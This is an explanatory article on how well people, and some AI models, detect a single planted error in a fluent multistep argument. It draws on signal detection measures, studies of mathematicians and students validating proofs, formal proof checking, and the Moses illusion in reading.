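# How well people spot a single planted error in a fluent multistep argument

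## What it means to spot an error, and how spotting is measured

A multistep argument reaches its conclusion through intermediate claims, each resting on earlier ones. Mathematical proofs, legal opinions, the reasoning in a patient's notes and the working that AI language models write out before they answer all have this form. One bad step can invalidate the argument, so anyone who uses such arguments depends on readers who can find it. To measure how well readers do this, researchers usually insert a mistake, called a planted error, into an otherwise sound text and see who notices. In a fluent text, one that reads easily, the wording doesn't show where the error is.

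The following argument is supposed to show that if n is an odd whole number greater than 1, then n³ − n is a multiple of 24.

1. n³ − n equals (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), the product of three whole numbers in a row.
2. Since n is odd, n − 1 and n + 1 are both even, so the product is a multiple of 4.
3. Among any three whole numbers in a row, one is a multiple of 3, so the product is a multiple of 3.
4. Being even and a multiple of 3, the product is a multiple of 6.
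5. A number that is a multiple of both 4 and 6 is a multiple of 4 × 6, which is 24.
6. Therefore n³ − n is a multiple of 24.

Step 5 is false because 12 is a multiple of both 4 and 6 but not of 24. The multiplication rule holds only for numbers with no common factor, and 4 and 6 share the factor 2. The conclusion is still true (3³ − 3 is 24, 5³ − 5 is 120, 7³ − 7 is 336), but the argument no longer gives a reason to believe it, because without step 5 the earlier steps establish only that n³ − n is a multiple of 12.

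The same thing has happened to professionals. In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. The proof won him great acclaim, according to *The four colour theorem*, an online history from the University of St Andrews. In 1890 Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, showed that the proof had a defect, and the theorem went back to being a conjecture. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer in 1976, which showed that Kempe's conclusion had been right despite the defect in his proof.

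All this applies to a step that the conclusion needs, but many errors occur elsewhere and leave the argument intact. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, examined 237 physics solutions written by AI models and found 24 that reached the right answer with a mistake in the working. The mistake broke the argument for the answer in only two of the 24. The others were slips that the model later repaired or abandoned, false side remarks, and numerical errors too small to matter.

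### Noticing, locating, explaining, repairing

Detection means judging correctly that an argument contains an error. Localisation means naming the step that contains it, here step 5. Explaining the error goes further, for instance by producing the number 12. Correcting it requires still more, in this case showing that n − 1 and n + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 4 and their product is a multiple of 8. Since 8 and 3 share no factor, the product is a multiple of 24.

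People who can find an error cannot always correct it. Heawood located and explained Kempe's mistake but could salvage only a weaker theorem, that five colours are enough. Kempe accepted the criticism and told the London Mathematical Society that he could not correct the proof. Scores for detecting, locating and correcting errors can also rank people differently. In *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024), two doctors checked 569 clinical notes, each of which was either correct or contained one planted error. The first doctor was right about whether a note contained an error 80% of the time and the second 72%. When the score also required identifying the right sentence, they got 66% and 67%. For corrections, which were scored by similarity to a reference answer, the first doctor got 0.45 and the second 0.71, though part of that gap is probably style, since the first doctor wrote longer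 corrections and the scoring handles synonyms poorly.

If a study measures only detection, readers can get credit for guessing. When half the arguments are flawed, a guess is right about half the time. Readers can also get credit for objecting for a bad reason. Someone who rejects the argument above because they distrust step 2, which is true, gets the same mark as someone who saw the problem with step 5. It is hard to know how often this happens unless researchers ask readers where the error is. Yeadon and colleagues asked this of eight AI models, which on average flagged 62% of the flawed solutions but also named the step containing the error in only 26%.

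Localisation is difficult in its own way because people disagree about where an error is. In a pilot for the same study, six annotators independently marked 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but 43% of the time on the exact step, or 64% if a difference of one step was allowed. The number argument shows how this can happen. One critic might blame step 2 because it extracts a factor of 4 when it should extract 8. Another might blame step 6 because its conclusion does not follow from what has been established. Yeadon and colleagues place the error at the earliest step that commits to a false claim, and they do not count a plausible claim with incomplete support as false. Under this rule, the error is at step 5. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), on locating errors in AI reasoning, likewise gives credit only for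 identifying the step where the trouble started, not for noticing that something later has gone wrong.

### Where the errors come from

Planted errors are convenient because researchers know where they are. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared how well people check several formats of reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before or alongside its answer. Errors that models make unprompted are hard to match across formats, so they planted one error in each flawed trace and verified it by hand.

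A drawback of planting errors is that the researcher sets the difficulty, often without meaning to. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewing systems. The first set of errors was so easy to find that the test was useless. Litvak made the errors subtler, largely by deleting information instead of inserting mistakes, and the best system then caught 71. All seven errors that no system caught were deletions. The score of 71 therefore applies only to this mixture of errors, and Litvak points out that nobody knows how closely it resembles the mixture in real papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which grades its planted errors as subtle, clear or blatant, gives a similar warning. Software testers met this problem in the 1970s, when they seeded programs with known bugs and used the share that went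 unfound to estimate the share of real bugs still in the code. The estimate is good only if the seeded bugs and the real ones are equally hard to find.

Natural errors are those an author makes while trying to be right, as Kempe did. Yeadon and colleagues used them because they avoid the question of whether a planted error is realistic, but someone then has to decide where the errors are. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, two AI models debated all of them, and the lead author resolved the disagreements. The human and AI labels agreed on whether there was an error in 79% of the solutions they both covered. When both marked a specific step, it was the same step 51% of the time. Some apparent misses by readers may therefore be mistakes in the answer key.

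Selected errors are ones that reach the reader because earlier readers missed them. Before Kempe's paper was published, a mathematician named Story read it and simplified parts of it without catching the error. Litvak's revision was also a mild form of selection, since errors that AI systems caught easily were dropped from the test. Selection is much stronger when a process repeatedly keeps whatever text readers approve of, as some AI training does (discussed in a later section). If a researcher plants errors without regard to difficulty, the hit rate will tend to overstate how well the same readers would catch errors that similar readers have already missed.

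### Hits, false alarms and d′

Suppose a reader sees a mix of flawed and sound arguments and flags some of them. The hit rate is the share of flawed arguments flagged. A false alarm is an objection to a sound argument or, when readers name steps, to a sound step. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound arguments flagged.

A hit rate means little by itself, because a reader who flags everything scores 100%. One of the models that Yeadon and colleagues tested flagged 97% of the flawed solutions but also 92% of the sound ones, and a ranking by hit rate would have put it first of eight. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, calls accuracy scores from tests with only one kind of item "a surprisingly common mistake", and a study with no sound arguments is such a test.

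Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians worked out in the 1950s for the study of perception, offers a way to separate skill from readiness to object. It assumes that each argument arouses some degree of suspicion in the reader. Flawed arguments arouse more on average, but the two ranges overlap: some sound arguments look fishy and some flawed ones look fine. The reader flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold, the criterion. Sensitivity is how far apart the two ranges lie, in other words how well the reader tells flawed arguments from sound ones. Response bias is the general readiness to say "flawed" or "sound" whatever the argument, and it depends on where the reader has put the criterion. (Papers in medicine and machine learning often use "sensitivity" for the hit rate, which is a different quantity.)

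The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. A rate of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1 and 16% about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the reader cannot tell the two kinds apart.

In a hypothetical test, two readers each judge 50 flawed and 50 sound arguments. Reader A flags 40 of the flawed ones and 20 of the sound ones. Reader B is more reluctant and flags 25 of the flawed ones and 5 of the sound ones. Both are right 70 times in 100, since A catches 40 flawed arguments and approves 30 sound ones, while B catches 25 and approves 45. But A's d′ is z(0.8) − z(0.4) = 0.842 + 0.253 ≈ 1.10, and B's is z(0.5) − z(0.1) = 0 + 1.282 ≈ 1.28, so by this measure B is somewhat better at telling sound arguments from flawed ones. If B became willing enough to flag 40% of the sound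 arguments, as A does, the theory predicts that B would catch about 85% of the flawed ones, compared with A's 80%.

The measure of response bias, c, is minus the average of the two z values. It is −0.29 for A and 0.64 for B. Under the convention in Stanislaw and Todorov's *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999), a negative value means a lean towards "yes", which here is a lean towards flagging. Separating bias from poor sensitivity matters because they need different remedies. Quality-control inspectors in factories often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in response bias. Remedies for failing eyesight or attention would not help in that case.

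A small difference in d′ is weak evidence of a real difference. The formula assumes that readers' suspicion is normally distributed for both flawed and sound arguments, with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal spread particularly doubtful. The spreads could easily differ here, because some flaws are blatant and others are nearly invisible. Testing the assumption requires readers to rate how sure they are, not just answer yes or no. Small samples also make d′ imprecise. With 50 arguments of each kind, the standard error of each d′ above is close to 0.3, so in a real study the gap between A and B could well be luck. When each person sees only a few arguments, readers often have a perfect hit rate or no false alarms, and the analyst must adjust that rate slightly before calculating d′.

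### When errors are rare

Prevalence is the share of the arguments a reader sees that contain an error. It was 50% in the example. The next example gives both readers 1,000 arguments, 20 of them flawed, so prevalence is 2%. It assumes that their hit and false-alarm rates stay the same.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| **50 flawed, 50 sound** | | |
| Hits | 40 | 25 |
| False alarms | 20 | 5 |
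| Correct verdicts | 70% | 70% |
| Flags that are correct | 67% | 83% |
| **20 flawed, 980 sound** | | |
| Hits | 16 | 10 |
| False alarms | 392 | 98 |
| Correct verdicts | 60% | 89% |
| Flags that are correct | 4% | 9% |

About 24 of every 25 objections from A are now mistaken, and about 10 of every 11 from B, though neither reader has become worse at spotting errors. Their overall accuracy, which was identical before, now differs by 29 percentage points. Overall accuracy is also nearly worthless as a guide to skill here, because someone who approved all 1,000 arguments without reading them would be right 98% of the time.

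B's higher d′ also doesn't settle which reader to employ. A finds six more errors than B but raises 294 more false alarms, or 49 for each extra error found. That might be worthwhile when checking the safety argument for a bridge, but not when checking student essays.

Most published studies fall at the top of this table. Errors appear in 51% of the notes in the test portion of MEDEC, 45% of the solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected, exactly half of the medical reasoning traces in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, and 75% of the copies of papers in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. High prevalence is sensible because a study in which only 2% of arguments were flawed would need an enormous number of arguments to measure a hit rate. But the accuracy such a study reports, and the share of flags that are correct, don't carry over to ordinary review, where errors are rarer. The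 hit and false-alarm rates can carry over, but only if readers keep the same criterion and take the same care when nearly everything they see is fine. Experiments on rare errors, described later with the clinical evidence, test whether they do.

### What to ask of a study

- Were the readers warned? The doctors in MEDEC had instructions to judge whether each note contained an error. A physician who reads a colleague's note in order to treat the patient has a different task in mind.
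- How many errors were there, and did readers know the number? With at most one error per text, as in MEDEC, a reader can stop at the first. Litvak put ten in each paper. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* spread its twelve errors per paper over three copies, to keep the density closer to that of a typical real paper.
- How long was the text? The traces that Lim and colleagues used averaged just under four steps, so a random choice of step would be right about a quarter of the time. Length also multiplies false alarms. A reader who wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, independently at each one, will object somewhere in 64% of sound fifty-step arguments.
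- Were there sound controls, and were they really sound? The most successful system in Litvak's test made 512 comments in order to catch its 71 errors. The original papers had faults that nobody had catalogued, so how many of the remaining comments were justified is unknown. Reviewing an unaltered copy of each paper, as *Auditing AI peer reviewers* does, gives an estimate of false alarms, though an unaltered paper may contain natural errors too.
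- Did readers have to name the step? Lim and colleagues asked for the step and then for the type of error, with three decoys among the five options, so that a vague suspicion which happened to land in the right place would have a chance to show itself.

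## Whether each step follows: students and mathematicians checking proofs

The false rule in the argument about multiples of 24 was written out, so a reader could test it with the number 12. Mathematicians usually leave out the rules that connect one line of a proof to the next, and rely on the reader to see why each line follows. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called this kind of connecting reason a warrant. A proof that included every warrant would be impractically long, so readers have to supply some themselves, and they may get them wrong or not supply them at all.

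In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) use "validation" to mean reading a purported proof to decide whether it is correct. They note that a validation is often much longer and more complex than the proof itself. The reader asks questions, recalls definitions, proves small results that the author skipped, and accepts or rejects each line. In their view, a reader who accepts a line without checking it has made a mistake even if the line is true, because they do not know that the proof is correct.

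One argument from their study shows what a reader has to add. A student wrote it in a take-home test, as a proof that if the square of a positive whole number n is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. Lightly reworded, it runs:

1. Let n be a whole number such that n² = 3x, where x is a whole number.
2. Then 3 divides n².
3. Since n² = 3x, n × n = 3x.
4. Thus 3 divides n.

All four lines are true, but lines 2 and 3 only restate line 1 and don't explain line 4. Replacing 3 with 4 throughout shows the problem. The argument then starts from n² = 4x and concludes that 4 divides n. If n is 6, the first three lines hold, since 36 = 4 × 9, but 4 does not divide 6. This version has the same form and reaches a false conclusion, so lines 1 to 3 can't be enough to establish line 4. The missing justification is that a prime that divides a product must divide at least one of its factors. This applies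 to 3, which is prime, but not to 4.

Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), divide reading such a line into three tasks: noticing that it needs a warrant, inferring what the warrant is, and judging whether the warrant is true. A reader can fail at any one of them. A reader who doesn't notice that a warrant is needed sees four true lines and accepts the proof. Another might infer that any number that divides a product divides one of its factors. That warrant is false, and a reader who relied on it would also have accepted the version with 4.

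### How students check

Selden and Selden gave this argument, which they call "The Gap", to eight undergraduates who were four or five weeks into a course on writing proofs. The students also read three other attempts at the same theorem. "The Real Thing" is sound, though untidy. "Errors Galore" uses n for two different numbers in a single equation and never properly reaches its conclusion. "The Converse" in effect assumes that n is a multiple of 3 and shows that n² is one too, which is the reverse of the theorem. The students did not see these names. They first tried to prove the theorem themselves, and two succeeded. They then judged each argument while thinking aloud. Finally, they reread all four and gave a last verdict.

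The eight students' first verdicts on the four arguments, 32 in all, were 46% right, 25% wrong and 28% "unsure". By the end, when "unsure" was no longer an option, 81% were right. Selden and Selden describe the initial performance as no better than chance. That is a little harsh, because it counts "unsure" as a failure, and 15 of the 23 firm verdicts were right. But three of the four arguments were flawed, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 75%. The share of flawed arguments that students rejected is more informative. It rose from 10 out of 24 at first to 18 out of 24 at the end, when all eight students also accepted the sound proof.

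The interviewer's questions seem to have caused much of the improvement. One student read "The Converse" aloud and said she thought it was a proof. The interviewer asked about her reasoning, and after some discussion the student noticed that the author had drawn a conclusion about m, not n. After 30 seconds of silence, she said she didn't think it was a proof. However, the interviewer was also the students' teacher and knew which arguments were flawed, although she never told them. There was also no comparison group, and some of the gain may have come from the second reading or from having seen all four attempts.

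The students mostly found local faults, such as the impossible equation n² = 9n² in "Errors Galore". Most spent considerable time on one line of that argument that contains four mistakes but doesn't affect whether the argument works. They usually missed structural faults. Only the two students who had earlier proved the theorem themselves said that "The Converse" proved the wrong statement. Many also relied on whether an argument made sense to them. One rightly rejected "The Gap" because she did not understand the reasoning, but accepted "The Converse" because it was the easiest to understand. When the interviewer asked how they read proofs, the students described sensible methods, such as going slowly, checking that each step followed, and reading more than once. Their first verdicts suggest that they could not reliably apply these methods.

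A false warrant, meaning an invalid reason for moving from one line to the next, can be harder to notice than a false line. For example, the square roots of 1, 2, 3 and so on increase at every step, and they eventually exceed any limit. Both statements are true, but the second does not follow from the first, because the sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on also increases at every step and never reaches 1. Lara Alcock and Keith Weber tested 13 mathematics students on a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. According to Weber's *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (2008), six students rejected the proof, but only two did so for a legitimate mathematical reason. The hit rate was therefore 46% counting verdicts alone, and 15% counting only rejections with a legitimate reason. Weber writes that most of the students did not infer and check warrants.

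### How mathematicians check

Weber then watched eight mathematicians, all active researchers but none in number theory, the subject of the proofs. They thought aloud while judging the four student attempts and then as many of four harder arguments as they had time for. Seven began by identifying the structure of the proof, for instance by checking what the author had assumed, before going through it line by line. This let them reject "The Converse" quickly. One stopped at its second line after seeing that the author was assuming the conclusion.

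Their line-by-line checking was often informal. Weber counted 225 occasions when a mathematician had to judge a statement. They accepted 122 statements immediately without comment, rejected 20 and could not decide on six. In the other 77 cases, they hesitated and then found a reason to accept the statement. In 15 of these they constructed something close to a proof of the missing step, in 33 they gave an informal reason, and in 19 they relied only on examples. The remaining ten did not fit a category. One mathematician, for example, accepted that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 8 whenever a is even, after checking that 3² + 1 is 10. The statement is true, but one example is weak evidence for it.

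Examples can also expose a bad step. One of the harder arguments was a purported proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. It depends on the claim that every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does too. The claim holds for 5 but fails for 9, whose only prime factor is 3. All eight mathematicians rejected the argument. Because 9 is the next number to try after 5, this result is little evidence of how well checking examples works when the smallest counterexample is large.

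Inglis and Alcock gave 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students at Loughborough University the same argument, the four student attempts, and one argument from calculus. Each person read the proofs alone, with no time limit, on a screen that tracked their eye movements. The table shows how many readers rejected each of the five arguments the studies share.

| Argument | Main fault | Students, 2003 (first verdict) | Students, 2012 | Mathematicians, 2008 | Mathematicians, 2012 |
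|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors Galore | Several false lines | 4 of 8 | 9 of 18 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 12 |
| The Converse | Assumes the conclusion | 2 of 8 | 7 of 18 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 12 |
| Infinitely many primes | One false general claim | not used | 10 of 18 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 12 |
| The Gap | Missing warrant | 4 of 8 | 14 of 18 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 12 |
| The Real Thing | None | 0 of 8 | 7 of 18 | 1 of 8 | 5 of 12 |

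The mathematicians in the two studies rejected the three arguments with clear mistakes in all 60 of their judgments. The Loughborough students rejected these arguments 48% of the time and the sound proof, "The Real Thing", 39% of the time. Pooled across students, this gives a d′ of roughly 0.2, which means their verdicts barely distinguished the flawed proofs from the sound one. The estimate is rough because it relies on a single sound proof.

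The eye movements suggest that the difference comes from mathematicians paying more attention to the words and to the connections between lines. Students spent 55% of their reading time on formulas and mathematicians 45%. Both groups spent a similar total time on formulas (370 and 349 seconds), but mathematicians spent longer on the words, where an author usually indicates how one statement depends on another. Mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for students. Most of the additional movements were between neighbouring lines, as if the readers were looking for the connection.

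To test that interpretation, Inglis and Alcock counted how often readers' eyes moved from a line of the argument about primes to the line before it and back. Mathematicians looked back in this way 14.9 more times at lines that needed a warrant than at lines that did not, whereas for students the difference was 5.0. Part of this contrast may arise because six of the transitions in the proof needed a warrant and only two did not, which means that people who look back more often everywhere will tend to show a larger difference. The students also looked back more where a warrant was needed, so Inglis and Alcock suggest that students may recognise the need for a warrant but then put less effort into finding one. Eye movements do not show whether a reader found the warrant.

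Mathematicians, like the students, were unreliable when describing how they read proofs. Several of Weber's participants said that they first skim a proof to get the big picture. But in the Loughborough study, the mathematicians first looked at the last line of a proof after about half of their total reading time, which is far too late for an initial skim. One said afterwards that she usually scans a proof before reading it closely, but her eye movements showed no such scan. These proofs were short, and skimming might be more useful in long ones, so Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, tracked mathematicians as they read entire research papers. They again found no evidence of skimming.

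### Missed errors or different standards

The bottom two rows of the table are harder to interpret because the mathematicians disagreed. Five of the 12 Loughborough mathematicians rejected a proof that Selden and Selden consider sound, and in both studies the mathematicians were split over "The Gap". Either some of them missed something or they were applying different standards.

Weber's interviews suggest that mathematicians reached different verdicts on "The Gap" because they applied different rules. All eight noticed the gap and saw that a standard theorem about primes would justify line 4, but they disagreed about whether the student was entitled to use the theorem without saying so. Five rejected the proof, two accepted it, and one said that it depended on whether the class had already covered the theorem. One who rejected it reasoned that the students presumably had not known the theorem,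 because the exercise would have been silly if they had.

The wording around a gap also affects how readers treat it. The second line of "The Converse" contains the same jump from n² to n, which the same theorem about primes would justify. All 20 mathematicians still rejected the argument, probably because its remaining lines work back towards n², which suggests that the student mistook the conclusion for a starting point.

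The mathematicians in the Loughborough study split six to six on whether a calculus argument was valid. The argument was that the integral of 1/x is the natural logarithm of x plus a constant. The usual rule for integrating a power of x fails for 1/x because it would require division by zero, so the argument applies the rule to powers closer and closer to 1/x, and the results approach the logarithm. One mathematician objected that the author had not made clear how they were defining the exponential function and the logarithm, and that the usual definitions go in the opposite order, though she bet that the argument worked. Another called it "probably valid" but complained of assumptions "hidden under the hood". The last line also relies on the unstated assumption that the integral of the limiting function is the limit of the integrals, which is true here but not in general.

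A larger study, *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013), asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge one purported proof from undergraduate calculus. They disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who rejected the proof were more confident than those who accepted it. When the researchers showed the accepters a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting the argument, most did not change their minds.

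If the accepters had missed a mistake, pointing it out should have changed their minds. Their refusal suggests that they thought the objection did not matter. The split between pure and applied mathematicians fits this explanation, since different fields may teach people to tolerate different omissions. In signal detection terms, accepters and rejecters would then differ in their criterion, not their sensitivity. Inglis and colleagues conclude that contemporary mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity.

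Some of the 109 could well have overlooked the issue rather than applied different standards. Someone who has found a specific problem has a good reason to be confident, whereas someone who accepts a proof may only have failed to find one, so missed problems would also explain the difference in confidence. People may also defend a verdict once they have given it, and a written objection is a weak substitute for a conversation. In Selden and Selden's experience, mathematicians who disagree about a proof tend to go through it together and end up agreeing either on an expanded version or on a mistake that cannot be fixed. As far as the reported results show, nobody in the 2013 study had that opportunity. The evidence for different standards still seems stronger, at least for this argument.

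The disagreement does not extend to proofs in general. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. They found a strong consensus that the typical proofs, which used standard methods of inference, were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, and knew that colleagues might not share their verdict. Together, these studies suggest that experts agree well when a written line is false but less well about how much an author may omit.

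When a researcher plants an error by deleting a warrant, an expert who passes the text may have filled the gap correctly and without much effort, whereas every competent reader should object to an inserted false line. The seven errors that no AI reviewer caught in Litvak's test were all deletions, and it is hard to tell from the verdict alone whether a reader missed a deletion or thought it harmless.

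### Training readers to explain each line

If students fail because they don't look for warrants, it might help to make them look. A technique from psychology called self-explanation does roughly this. Readers stop to explain to themselves how each new statement relates to what they have already read or know. In one earlier experiment reviewed by Inglis and Alcock, school students who explained a biology text to themselves as they read learned significantly more than students who read it twice. In another, a short training package raised scores on a comprehension test by 30%. Inglis and Alcock thought that similar training might help students validate proofs, but they had not tested it.

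In *Self-explanation training improves proof comprehension* (2014), Hodds, Alcock and Inglis gave undergraduates a booklet that taught them to explain the logical connections in a proof. These students did better on comprehension tests than students who had not received the training. *Investigating and improving undergraduate proof comprehension* (2015), by Alcock, Hodds and colleagues, describes the wider research programme, which combined such teaching experiments with eye tracking and aimed to help students read mathematics effectively.

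The experiments measured understanding and did not test whether trained students were better at finding errors. The skill might transfer, because a reader who explains line 4 of "The Gap" has to state a warrant and may then notice that it is doubtful. But a reader who expects a proof to be correct can also find an explanation that makes a bad step seem valid. One of Weber's mathematicians began explaining line 4 by saying that if there is a 3 on one side, there is a 3 on the other. He then added the essential point, that 3 is prime. A student who stopped after the first remark would have a satisfying explanation that works equally well for the false version with 4.

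An experiment could settle whether training helps by giving trained and untrained students a mix of flawed and sound proofs, asking them to name any bad step, and comparing how well each group tells flawed proofs from sound ones. The closest existing evidence comes from Selden and Selden's interviews, in which students got better at catching flaws and still accepted the sound proof. But the interviews involved only eight students, and a teacher was asking the questions.

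Simply telling people to check a proof may not achieve much. In another eye-tracking experiment from the same research group, experts and novices each read two proofs, one to understand it and the other to assess its validity. The differences in how they read for the two tasks were negligible. Perhaps people who read mathematics carefully are always checking it, or perhaps some readers who are asked to validate a proof read it as usual and then give a verdict. Eye movements don't show which explanation is right, because a reader who glances back at the previous line may or may not be checking that the new line follows from it.

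### What machine checking finds

A proof assistant, such as the program Lean, can check a proof without relying on anyone to notice a gap. It accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from definitions and results that it has already checked. Anyone translating an ordinary proof into this form therefore has to supply all the missing warrants. Lean would not accept line 4 of "The Gap" until the writer cited or proved the fact about primes. In the version with 4, the corresponding claim is false, so the writer could not supply a warrant. This separates a harmless omission from a real error, though people still have to make sure that the formal statement of the theorem means what they intended.

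In "Formalizing the Enormous Theorem" (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, produced the computer-checked version in 24 days. They found errors in the published arguments, but most were minor and the theorem still held.

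Experts had passed these errors, so the mathematicians' perfect record on three short arguments does not carry over to the published literature. The share of errors that readers catch there can't be calculated, because there is no count of the errors they removed before publication. Referees may also have noticed some of the minor errors and let them stand because they knew how to repair them. According to Scientific American, journals commonly accept proofs with small, easily fixed flaws, and a team of expert graders recently applied the same standard to proofs written by AI models.

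Many people who read a published proof do not check it, so a widely read proof may have had very few checks. *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (Weber and Mejia-Ramos, 2011) lists appeal to the authority of other mathematicians who have read a proof among the strategies mathematicians use, along with reading it line by line or in larger modules. Six of the eight mathematicians in Weber's study said they would check a colleague's proof differently from a student's, and four said they were more inclined to assume a dubious statement was wrong if a student had written it. One said that he does not read the proofs in research papers. If he is convinced that a result is true, he said, "I can just believe it".

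## Understanding a text without checking it

People who read one proof to understand it and another to assess it moved their eyes almost the same way, so it remains unclear how much checking ordinary reading includes. Psychologists have studied this with everyday prose since the 1970s, mostly by planting a false word or a contradiction and seeing who notices. Readers caught many of the errors but missed some that seem obvious, often while believing they had understood the text.

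In the usual explanation, readers build a mental picture of the people, things and events in a text, which psychologists call a situation model, and fit each new sentence into it. This takes a lot of guesswork. Someone who reads that Anna dropped a glass and went to fetch a broom will assume, without being told, that the glass broke. The same habit can hide a contradiction. Suppose that in a story the museum closes at five and, a page later, Anna buys her ticket there at six. One reader may assume that the museum stayed open late that day, without realising that this was their own idea. Another may have forgotten the closing time and never compare the two statements. Richter and Singer (2017) examine how readers revise situation models and note that they often fail to do so even when they should.

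### The Moses illusion

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", although in the Bible Noah took the animals. Erickson and Mattson, who first studied the effect in 1981, warned participants that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that, on four such questions, people who knew the correct facts still answered as if the question had no error 52% of the time. When Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements that began with the wrong name, and asked whether each was true or false, the rate fell to 26.5%.

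The illusion depends on how closely the wrong name resembles the right one. It disappeared when the researchers replaced Moses with Nixon. Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, tabulates the studies published up to 2001. In one Dutch experiment, people overlooked 29% of wrong names that were closely related to the right one and 16% of those that were less related. The early evidence on similar-sounding names is weaker. Erickson and Mattson found that people overlooked 13.5% of them on average, but the rates on the four questions were 0%, 0%, 1% and 53%, so almost all of the effect came from one question.

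The leading explanation is partial matching. To answer a question, people have to find the relevant facts in memory, and because the question rarely uses the words in which they learned those facts, they have to accept an approximate match. In the Ark question, everything except the name fits the story of Noah, and the name fits partly. Song and Schwarz (2008) point out in *Fluency and the detection of misleading questions* that Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God involving water. On one version of this account, people inspect a word closely only if a quick first comparison suggests a mismatch, as it does for Nixon but not for Moses.

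In *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) reject three other explanations, mainly because of earlier experiments by Reder and Kusbit. The first is that people notice the wrong name but answer anyway to be cooperative. If so, reporting errors should be easier than ignoring them, but participants told to ignore errors were faster and more accurate than those told to report them. The second is that people don't read the name properly, but if anything, they spent longer on a wrong name when they missed it than when they caught it. The third is that people can't recall the right fact at that moment, but participants who studied the facts just beforehand answered faster and knew more of the answers without catching more errors.

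Speckmann and Unkelbach thought that the evidence against cooperation relied too much on participants remembering and following instructions. They gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted, and always included the option "can't say" for questions that had no answer. The students chose the ordinary answer to 49% of the distorted questions and "can't say" for 39%. They also chose "can't say" for 11% of the undistorted questions, which gives a d′ of about 1. Some of the misses must reflect ignorance, since other students from the same population knew only about 70% of the facts. In two more experiments, participants could win or lose money on their answers, and the illusion became only slightly weaker.

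*Bilinguals are better than monolinguals in detecting manipulative discourse* suggests another explanation, that people settle for a "good enough" interpretation and never work out the full meaning of the question. This is hard to distinguish from partial matching from people's answers alone.

Kamas and colleagues also found that a higher detection rate does not always mean better checking. Participants detected 62% of distortions instead of 40% when they only had to look for them and not answer the questions, but their false alarms rose from 5% to 11%, and their sensitivity did not change reliably. Printing the wrong name in capitals did improve sensitivity, but it also made people readier to object to any question with a capitalised word, and the illusion rate fell only from 34% to 25%. In a Dutch experiment in Büttner's table, people overlooked 18% of the distortions when the instructions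 stressed accuracy and 33% when they gave accuracy and speed equal weight, but the table does not report false alarms, so the difference may not reflect better checking.

In a final experiment, Kamas and colleagues first asked some participants a question that highlighted what was distinctive about the wrong name, such as which sea Moses parted. According to Büttner, the illusion rate was 30% after such a question and 42% after an irrelevant one. Apparently, people can look straight at a word and still compare only some of its features. Readers may miss a false rule in an argument for a similar reason. The false rule about multiples of 4 and 6 closely resembles the true rule for numbers with no common factor, so a reader who checks only that some familiar rule has roughly this form will accept it.

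### Texts that contradict themselves

The Ark question contradicts something the reader learned elsewhere, but readers can in principle catch a contradiction within a text without outside knowledge. Markman (1979), in *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, gave elementary-school children essays that contradicted themselves. The children noticed explicit contradictions more often than implicit ones, but even 12-year-olds judged many of the essays comprehensible. A child who misses a contradiction may have failed to store one of the statements, or may have stored both without comparing them. *What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text* sets out to test this distinction. Markman's children recalled the information well, could draw the necessary inferences, and were not generally reluctant to question the experimenter, so they probably did not compare the statements.

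Adults miss contradictions too. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) first used a 1,600-word text about visual perception in which a late passage contradicted what readers should have inferred from the earlier parts. In two preliminary studies, 92% and 95% of readers were confident that they understood this passage. Interviews after the second study found no reader who had noticed the contradiction but not mentioned it. However, only 63% and 47% of the readers in that study were confident that they understood the two earlier passages, so many may not have understood the text well enough to see a contradiction.

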